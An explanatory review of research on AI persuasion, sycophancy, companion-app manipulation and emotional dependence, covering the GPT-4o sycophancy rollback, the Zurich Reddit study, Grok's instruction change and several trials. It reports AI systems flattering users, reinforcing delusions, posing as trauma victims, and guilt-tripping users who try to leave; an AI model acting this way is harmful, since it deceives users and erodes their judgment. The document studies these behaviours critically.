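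Even a tiny effect could decide a close election. Suppose that every voter used the same assistant, that it quietly favoured one side, and that the 1-point estimate is correct. The assistant could win over only people who didn't already support that side. If they were half the electorate, that side would gain about half a point of the total vote, shifting the margin by about one point. Some elections are closer than that. But voters use several different assistants, many use none, and opinions on candidates tend to be firmer than opinions on basic income, so the real shift would probably be smaller. This estimate also leaves out any effect that users have on each other, which models with a constant AI influence are meant to include.

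### What happened when people tried it

Governments and campaigners have used AI to try to influence the public, mostly by mass-producing posts rather than through assistants. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli recounts that the first report covered five operations and scored each at 2 or lower on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

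These reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and successful ones may be better hidden. A low score also reflects poor distribution more than weak arguments. The operations seem to have failed to find an audience, which experiments get by paying participants.

Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Democrats nevertheless beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is only weak evidence that the adverts didn't work, because too many other things affect an election, and Republicans might have done worse without them. Most of the money also paid for something unlike the conversations in the experiments, since an advert can't answer a viewer's objections.

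Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, likewise gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. But Linch also gives an important counterexample from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there for about four months. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that have changed or seriously challenged their view, or about one for every 13 comments. Linch places the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

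*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. The researchers' accounts also manipulated people, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, and the forum's users didn't know they were arguing with a machine. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry. The study remains some of the best evidence that AI can persuade people who have not signed up for an experiment, but the forum's users had asked for counterarguments. A delta also doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a week later.

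The clearest public case of an assistant pushing a political claim on its users came in May 2025. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The episode showed that one change to an assistant's instructions can put a claim in front of many people at once, even if they haven't asked about the subject.

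Users quickly noticed that Grok's answers about South Africa had nothing to do with their questions, and newspapers reported it within days. Nobody measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind. A more careful company would presumably hide its aim better, as the stealth assistant did, but it would then have to wait for relevant conversations and keep its arguments short.

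## Do AI products manipulate their own users, and what would make them do so?

Researchers told the assistant in the stealth experiment to argue about basic income, but an AI product can also come to manipulate its users without anyone intending it. Companies train assistants partly on what users approve of, and many earn more when people stay longer. These incentives can reward flattery or pleas not to leave.

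### How training can reward flattery

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to give good replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline a common method for this second stage:

1. People compare or rate replies.
2. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those ratings, because people can't rate every reply the assistant will write.
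3. The assistant writes replies to many prompts, and the preference model scores them.
4. Training software adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Suppose a man who has shouted at his sister asks an AI assistant about it and rates two replies. One suggests he apologise, and the other tells him that his feelings are valid. If most people in his position prefer the second, the preference model learns to give approving replies high scores, and training then makes the assistant more approving. He rates the replies within seconds, so if his sister later stops calling and he regrets not apologising, the training data won't include that regret.

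*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, argues that satisfaction in the moment is a poor guide to what benefits people over time. It compares assistants with the systems that recommend videos and posts. Platforms first tuned those systems for clicks, then for longer-term measures such as whether users kept coming back. But people can keep coming back to something that is bad for them, so measuring over a longer period doesn't solve the problem by itself.

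Developers usually reward replies for being correct, safe and in line with written principles as well as for winning approval, so how much training encourages flattery depends on the weight each reward gets.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI got that weighting wrong in an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

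The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

User approval misled OpenAI a second time when the company decided whether to release the update. A small group of users had tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy yet and went with the users' verdict.

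This is the clearest known case of the mechanism in a mass product, but OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and its account doesn't separate the effects. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. The flattery was obvious enough for the company to notice within days, but a milder version might have passed the same checks and stayed in the product.

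### Engagement, subscriptions and advertising

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their users. A subscription brings in money only while the customer renews it. Longer chats don't directly raise that income, and the company has to pay for the computing power behind each reply. Advertising gives a company more reason to encourage extra use, because every additional conversation is another chance to show an advert.

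In February 2026, OpenAI began showing adverts to people on ChatGPT's free plan and its paid Go plan. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to adverts. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the service covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. It also reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

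The first adverts were sponsored links at the bottom of the chat. A labelled link to a meal kit under a recipe is open persuasion, but it would be manipulation if the recipe were secretly changed because a food company had paid. OpenAI has pledged to keep adverts from influencing answers. Battelle doubts that the pledge will hold, because the company has reserved the right to add new formats and ways of selling adverts, but he offers no evidence that adverts have changed any answer. Even if adverts never influence an answer, advertising could still affect users, because it gives a company a reason to prefer versions of the assistant that keep people talking.

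### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Many companion apps rely on subscriptions, in-app purchases or adverts, and some put emotional pressure on users who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user 200 times on each app, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional pressure. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. Others claimed to be hurt, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or role-played holding the user back.

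| App | Goodbyes met with manipulation | Adverts | Paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. To find out whether such replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics tested kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

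The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages, and it starts from a very low base. The largest gain in time was about 80 seconds. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to write more after all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative message, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% were polite, while 15% showed discomfort or pushed back.

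These replies fit the definition of manipulation well, because they use a person's curiosity or courtesy to override a decision the person has just announced. One such reply does little harm, but the experiment doesn't show how hundreds of them affect someone who talks to a companion every night.

The most effective tactic may not drive customers away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating rose from 46 to 74 out of 100 when the companion grabbed the user's arm, but it was 43 for the "one more thing" message, so a company could use that message without losing many customers.

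De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers wrote these tactics into the apps' instructions or whether the tactics emerged from training. The table only weakly supports the idea that revenue explains them. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none, but it is a single case, and Chai, which carries adverts, had the lowest rate of the other five. Role-play may explain some of the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend might beg the user to stay.

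### Signs of distortion in 1.5 million conversations

General-purpose assistants have a much larger audience, and the best evidence about them comes from Anthropic's own records. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked there at the time, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave people less in charge of their own lives:

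- **Distorted beliefs.** The assistant confirms or supplies a false picture of reality, for example by agreeing that a series of computer glitches proves that someone is spying on the user.
- **Distorted value judgments.** The user hands over moral questions, such as whether they are a good person or whether their partner deserves forgiveness.
- **Distorted actions.** The user hands over decisions or words that ought to express their own values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

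To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The low overall rates therefore partly reflect how many people use Claude to write code.

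The assistant usually agreed with what the user already believed or spoke confidently about something it couldn't know, most often another person's thoughts or feelings. It seldom made things up. For example, a woman might describe three arguments with her boyfriend, and the assistant might tell her he is "clearly a narcissist", a diagnosis based only on her side of the story. In most of these conversations, users had asked for this kind of confirmation.

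### Potential and actual harm

All these figures count conversations that could have distorted someone's beliefs, judgments or actions. Sharma and colleagues also searched the moderate and severe cases for signs that this had happened. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and in some cases had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it, with comments such as "It wasn't me." The researchers found no signs that users' value judgments had been distorted.

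They regard these rates as minimums, since someone who regrets a message is unlikely to go back and tell the chatbot. But some of the cases counted are probably mistakes, because a model that reads a transcript can't check whether the user's neighbour really is harassing them.

Rates this low are also sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly marked just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the 0.076% reported. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that much agreement doesn't rule out such a small error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

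Even a rare risk can affect many conversations when AI use is widespread. If assistants hold 100 million conversations a day, and other companies' assistants and users resemble Claude's, the measured rate of 0.076% would mean that 76,000 conversations a day carry a severe risk of distortion.

The number of people affected depends on how those conversations are spread across users. If everyone has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, and each carries the same one-in-a-thousand risk, about 40% of users will have at least one severe conversation in a year. If the risk instead falls entirely on 1% of users, one in ten of their conversations will be severe, or about one a week. That would be a serious problem for a few people rather than a minor nuisance for many. The study's data can't show which pattern is closer to the truth, because each conversation was examined separately. Some concentration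 is likely, though, because rates of distortion were higher in the roughly 1 in 300 conversations that showed severe distress.

### Users' ratings and the rise since 2025

A second dataset shows how users feel about such conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted or made moral judgments against their own values, which often meant that they expressed regret. (Such judgments did turn up in this dataset, unlike in the first.)

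The training mechanism can cause harm only if this pattern exists. A company that trained its model to earn these ratings would be rewarding distortion, at least until users noticed it. The comparison doesn't prove that users approved because of the distortion, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Preference models may be less of a problem than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose the best reply from increasingly large batches. Larger batches would have amplified any preference for or against harmful replies. The share of harmful replies chosen hardly changed, so the preference model neither encouraged them nor prevented them.

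Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the releases alone wouldn't explain why it continued for several months. The cause is unknown. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of the ratings.

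### Delusions reinforced in long chats

In the most serious reports, people developed delusions during long exchanges with a chatbot, such as believing they had made a great discovery in physics or that the chatbot was conscious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

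The researchers chose these logs because something had gone wrong, so we can't use the logs to estimate how often that happens. The researchers also didn't compare them with ordinary conversations, where sycophancy may be common too. Some of these people might have become delusional without a chatbot.

A chatbot's agreement could feed a user's delusion. Suppose a man gives his new theory of gravity a 1% chance of being right and assumes that a chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. Each time it agrees, he should triple the odds. If he treats five rounds of agreement as independent evidence, the odds rise from 1:99 to 243:99, and he is 71% sure. His arithmetic is right, but his assumption is wrong because the chatbot would have agreed with anything. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model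 to argue that even a perfectly rational user can spiral in this way.

Nobody knows how often this happens. The same paper reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases, and that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths. Both counts include only cases that came to light. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of 800 million people. But people have psychosis and mania without chatbots, so that figure doesn't measure how many cases ChatGPT caused or worsened. The 0.076% from the Claude study covers fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions, so it isn't a rate of delusion either.

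Outside researchers can't easily get better evidence, because the conversations are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that works from court documents for this reason.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 677 test conversations built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It found that the chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of such spirals.

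### Can a system without intent manipulate?

In ordinary speech, calling someone a manipulator implies that they want something. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) stays close to that meaning, defining manipulation as strategic, covert influence towards the manipulator's "predefined goals". On this view, an assistant that flatters users because flattery scored well in training has a fault that the company should fix, but it isn't manipulating anyone.

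The opposing view is that software can manipulate people without having aims. Someone who hears "I exist solely for you" and keeps chatting out of guilt is affected in the same way whether or not the software intended it. The effect also isn't an accident, because training selects replies for how they affect people. If guilt keeps users talking and the company rewards long chats in training, guilt-inducing replies will become more common even if nobody planned them.

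Tests of models don't settle whether AI products manipulate their users. Yue and colleagues ran 13,000 conversations between 13 models and simulated users, and flattering feedback was among the models' most frequent tactics. But a hidden instruction set each model's main objective, so some of the intent behind these tactics may have come from the researchers.

In practice, it is more useful to ask what the company knew than whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. OpenAI didn't set out to make GPT-4o flatter people, and it withdrew the update when it saw the result. But if a company learned that its AI companions' pleas kept users from leaving, and left them in for that reason, it would be manipulating its users even if the model intended nothing.

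### When users choose to defer

Many people who let an assistant decide for them may be making a reasonable choice. Patients follow doctors' advice without checking the research, and someone who dreads writing to a landlord may be glad to send a letter that a chatbot wrote. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't harmful in itself and that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer. Denton and colleagues worry about paternalism. Developers who override users' preferences for the users' long-term good must decide what that good is, and cultures and individuals disagree about it.

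This objection is strongest for actions, because much of what the Claude study counts as a risk is help that people requested and may never regret. It is weaker for beliefs. A man who asks whether his colleagues are plotting against him wants the truth, and he hasn't agreed to hear whatever pleases him. His thumbs-up can't count as consent either, because he doesn't know the answer is wrong when he gives it.

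### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

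The Act covers techniques with either a distorting aim or a distorting effect, and its preamble says that the provider need not have intended the harm. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that it meant no harm.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that the companion apps' goodbye tactics match the kind of manipulation the Act describes. The apps could still fall outside the Act because it requires significant harm, and a regulator would struggle to show that 80 extra seconds of chat did serious damage. Harm would be much easier to show in a case of reinforced delusion, but the regulator would also have to prove that the chatbot's flattery caused it.

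## How does emotional dependence on AI form?

An AI companion's plea to stay can keep someone chatting for another minute or so, but emotional dependence takes longer to develop. To see it form, researchers have to follow the same people for weeks and measure separately how much they enjoy the AI and how much they would miss it.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together. Someone who enjoys a café goes back to it, and stops going when the coffee gets worse. But people can keep wanting an experience they no longer like, as when a gambler keeps playing a slot machine that stopped being fun hours ago.

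This separation of wanting from pleasure is a warning sign of dependence because people normally cut back on an activity when the pleasure fades. A person whose wanting no longer depends on pleasure can keep spending time on something they enjoy less and less, and may lose sleep or see less of friends as a result.

The same pattern occurs in most marriages, where excitement fades even as the partners come to miss each other more when they are apart, so it isn't proof of a problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that a healthy relationship brings benefits as it matures, so researchers also need to check whether contact with AI leaves people better off.

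### Turning a model's warmth up and down

In 2025 Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with 3,534 UK adults to measure the effects of relationship-seeking AI. This kind of model acts as if it wants a bond with the user by simulating emotion, claiming experiences of its own and showing personal interest. If a nurse mentions a bad night shift, it might reply that it had been hoping to hear from her and that it has hard days too. A relationship-avoiding model would only give her advice on sleeping in daylight.

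The researchers made both kinds from one model, Meta's Llama 3.1, with a technique called a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ (lambda) for its strength. The researchers found v using almost 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one warm reply and one detached reply. They adjusted v until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the detached reply more likely. They could set λ anywhere between −1, the most detached, and +1, the most relationship-seeking.

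Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to drop them. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a chat, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Raising λ from −1.5 to +1.5 had the side effect of increasing the model's score on a test of sycophancy from 37% to 89%. Participants with a warmer model probably also had a more agreeable one, so the trials can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

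### Four weeks of daily chats

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Software randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ. It also assigned them either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and a model with or without memory of earlier chats. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

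After every chat, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was. Each Friday they answered questions about attachment, including how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers call this separation distress. The table shows how much higher the average rating was with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones.

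| Rating from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's chats are over | 6.0 |
| Feels understood by the AI and connected to it | 10.3 |
| Relies on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Sees the AI as more of a friend than a tool | 14.5 |

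Liking and wanting diverged over the month. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week in every group, while the feeling of being understood declined. Both changes were slightly faster with the warmer models.

This pattern only partly fits the warning sign. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points over the whole month. Ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session, so just over half of the narrowing between the two came from people liking the cold models more.

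Most of the rise in distress came in the last week. On the first three Fridays, participants knew that the AI would be back on Monday, and on the fourth they knew that it wouldn't. The rise may therefore show that people mind losing the AI permanently more than losing it for a weekend, not that their attachment had grown steadily. The 6-point difference between warm and cold models is better evidence of attachment, because both groups lost the AI at the same time.

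Kirk and colleagues also found that, for 23% of individual participants, liking fell over the month while separation distress rose. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. The difference was larger between people who discussed their feelings with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a cold one. About 27% of the first group showed the pattern, compared with 18% of the second, or one extra case for every 11 people.

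These people weren't necessarily dependent, because the researchers sorted participants by whether each measure went up or down. Someone whose enjoyment fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point could be in this group.

### Moderate warmth attracts people most

Engagement, separation distress and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at the maximum of 1. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A model that claims to have had a childhood or gushes over every message may put people off in the same way.

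Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 commercial models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking each reply was, from 1 to 10. Scores rose by almost one point a year. The median model released in 2025 matched the steered model at λ = 0.28, slightly closer to the most attractive setting than to the neutral setting of 0.

Models have probably become warmer because developers train them on users' approval. Developers mostly collect ratings after short exchanges, when warm models have their biggest advantage. The trend need not continue, because a company can make its next model less warm.

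### What people did at the end, and how they felt

People's answers about their own feelings can be unreliable, so the researchers also tested behaviour. On the last day, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported more separation distress than the rest, at 66 points compared with 36.

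The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which implies that about 28% said goodbye in the short trial. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, and they may say goodbye out of politeness. Warm models also drew no more goodbyes on average than cold ones, partly because quite a few people said goodbye to the coldest model. Of those people, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

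In one trial, using a relationship-seeking model for a month made people say they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, and so did a month of emotional conversations. A single conversation had no detectable effect on these intentions. The trial didn't track whether people later acted on them.

A month with a relationship-seeking model also led people to rate AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 5 points higher on whether they really are conscious or have feelings, although most people still thought not. Memory, which companies promote as a way to make assistants more personal, made little difference to attachment. People found the warmer versions more personalised even when their model had no memory.

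None of this improved people's mental health. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was 0.00 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average benefit or harm was likely tiny. People felt about 2.5 points more positive right after talking to a warm model, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

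People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. Compared with people in the short trial, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. That suggests a missed benefit more than direct harm, though this again compares groups that weren't randomly assigned. The model was also general-purpose, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots that clinicians designed for therapy.

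### Does heavier use cause dependence?

Neither of the two large trials randomised how much time people spent with the model. Kirk and colleagues randomised the model's warmth. In the other trial, which MIT Media Lab researchers ran with OpenAI, 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*).

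In the experiment reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the assigned conditions had no significant effect on emotional dependence, problematic use, loneliness or time spent with other people. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse on these measures, whatever condition they were in. Dependence and problematic use rose significantly in the tenths of the sample that spent the most time with it.

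This doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone, because participants decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot. A man whose marriage breaks up in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night and score higher on dependence at the end. The break-up would explain both, and researchers couldn't correct for it with a questionnaire from the first day. Dependence may also come first and lead to longer chats. And questions about problematic use partly measure excessive use, so heavy users will tend to score higher even if the chatbot does them no harm.

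To find out whether using AI more causes emotional dependence, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use it. They could, for example, limit half the participants to ten minutes a day and ask the other half to chat for an hour a day, then compare the two groups, keeping people who ignored the instructions in their assigned group.

The finding that the assigned conditions had no effect is also uncertain. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, the trial could easily have missed an effect much smaller than 0.2 SD. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, so the comparison leaves out any effect in the first few days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 39% finished, and those who became bored or uncomfortable may have been the most likely to leave. The UK trial had about 800 people on each side of its main comparison and contrasted more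 extreme styles, so it was better able to detect a small effect of the AI's personality.

Phang and colleagues report some differences between conditions, such as lower dependence among voice users than text users once the analysis held time spent constant. But the assigned mode can affect how long people chat, and someone who chats for an hour by voice may differ from someone who chats for an hour by text. Adjusting for time can therefore create differences that random assignment had removed. Fang and colleagues' statement that the conditions had no significant effect is the safer summary.

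### A small group of very emotional users

Averages can also hide strong reactions in a few people. OpenAI's records of ordinary use suggest that emotional use is very unevenly spread among users. Phang and colleagues used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and possible dependence, without anyone reading the text. They focused on people who were among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day in late 2024 or soon after.

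Even among roughly 6,000 of these heavy users, most showed any given sign rarely or never, typically in less than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of their conversations for a few people. So heavy use and emotional use overlap, but most heavy users of a voice assistant don't treat it as a confidant.

The researchers then followed the heavy users for up to three months. Emotional signs stayed level or declined for most of them and rose for a small group. If contact with the AI normally led to dependence, these signs should have become more common for most of the users. For the small group, it isn't clear from the records whether the AI or something else in their lives caused the rise.

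OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and those who did showed more signs of emotion in their conversations. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to say that a change in ChatGPT's voice or personality would upset them.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The figure depends on the threshold the company's software uses to identify attachment. It also counts only signs in a single week's messages, so it misses people whose attachment doesn't show in what they write.

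### Companions that seem to need their users

People can also keep going back to an AI companion out of a sense of duty, as well as from liking or wanting. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that said they needed the user, called the relationship irreplaceable or made affection depend on how much the user put in. Some users felt responsible for the companion's feelings and returned to reassure it. They might have found those visits hard to stop even if they got little pleasure from them.

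Some apps have features that encourage emotional dependence. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes games that unlock new abilities for frequent users and chatbots that appear to depend on a daily visit. It also cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who felt closer to their companion reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The survey recruited from social media groups for fans of companion chatbots, so it probably missed people who had tried Replika and lost interest.

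A lack of other support can also deepen reliance on AI. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Another returned to a companion called Psychologist whenever stress built up. For people like these, using AI may be a response to isolation as much as a cause of it, and interviews and chat logs can't separate the two.

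### Attachment, addiction or ordinary reliance?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, examined 12 studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the review concluded the bonds can matter to people, but the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

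The objection rests on strict definitions. In attachment theory, which grew out of research on children and their carers, a person is attached to someone if they:

- want to stay close to that person;
- turn to them for comfort when distressed;
- feel secure enough with their support to explore the world;
- become upset when separated from them.

Addiction requires losing control over the habit, neglecting other parts of life, or continuing despite conflict and harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every evening may meet none of these conditions.

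The review interprets studies without combining their numbers, and Impram and colleagues describe their set of 12 as incomplete because the records of the original search did not survive. Still, the distinction they draw applies well to the trials. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at separation directly, and one of their questions, about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, comes close to measuring whether people seek comfort from it. They didn't test whether the AI gave people the confidence to do other things. They also avoid calling their participants addicted, and suggest that time lost to other activities describes the risk better.

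By contrast, Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. Their paper is a viewpoint that draws on early clinical observations, so it offers a hypothesis to test and doesn't supply the evidence the review found missing.

Several kinds of study could test whether emotional dependence on AI companions involves attachment or addiction. To test for attachment, researchers could put users under mild stress and see whether they turn to their companion before other sources of comfort, whether it calms them more than an unfamiliar chatbot does, and whether they then take on a hard task more readily. To test for addiction, clinicians could interview heavy users over a year about failed attempts to cut down and about neglected work, sleep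 or relationships. Asking a random half of these users to stop for two weeks would show whether they could, and how they felt without the companion.

Studies of emotional dependence on AI need questionnaires that measure dependence separately from fondness. Research@SMU (2026), a publication of Singapore Management University, describes separate scales for attachment to AI and dependency on generative AI. The researchers developed the attachment scale in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States.

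The dispute matters less for emotional dependence, which has less strict criteria than addiction and doesn't require a clinical diagnosis. The trials provide good evidence of mild distress at separation, but much less evidence about whether people can cut down, which is the part of the definition closest to addiction.

### When a model disappears

Companies sometimes separate users from a chatbot they are attached to, which researchers would hesitate to do. In February 2023 Replika's owner abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder and less flattering. After complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

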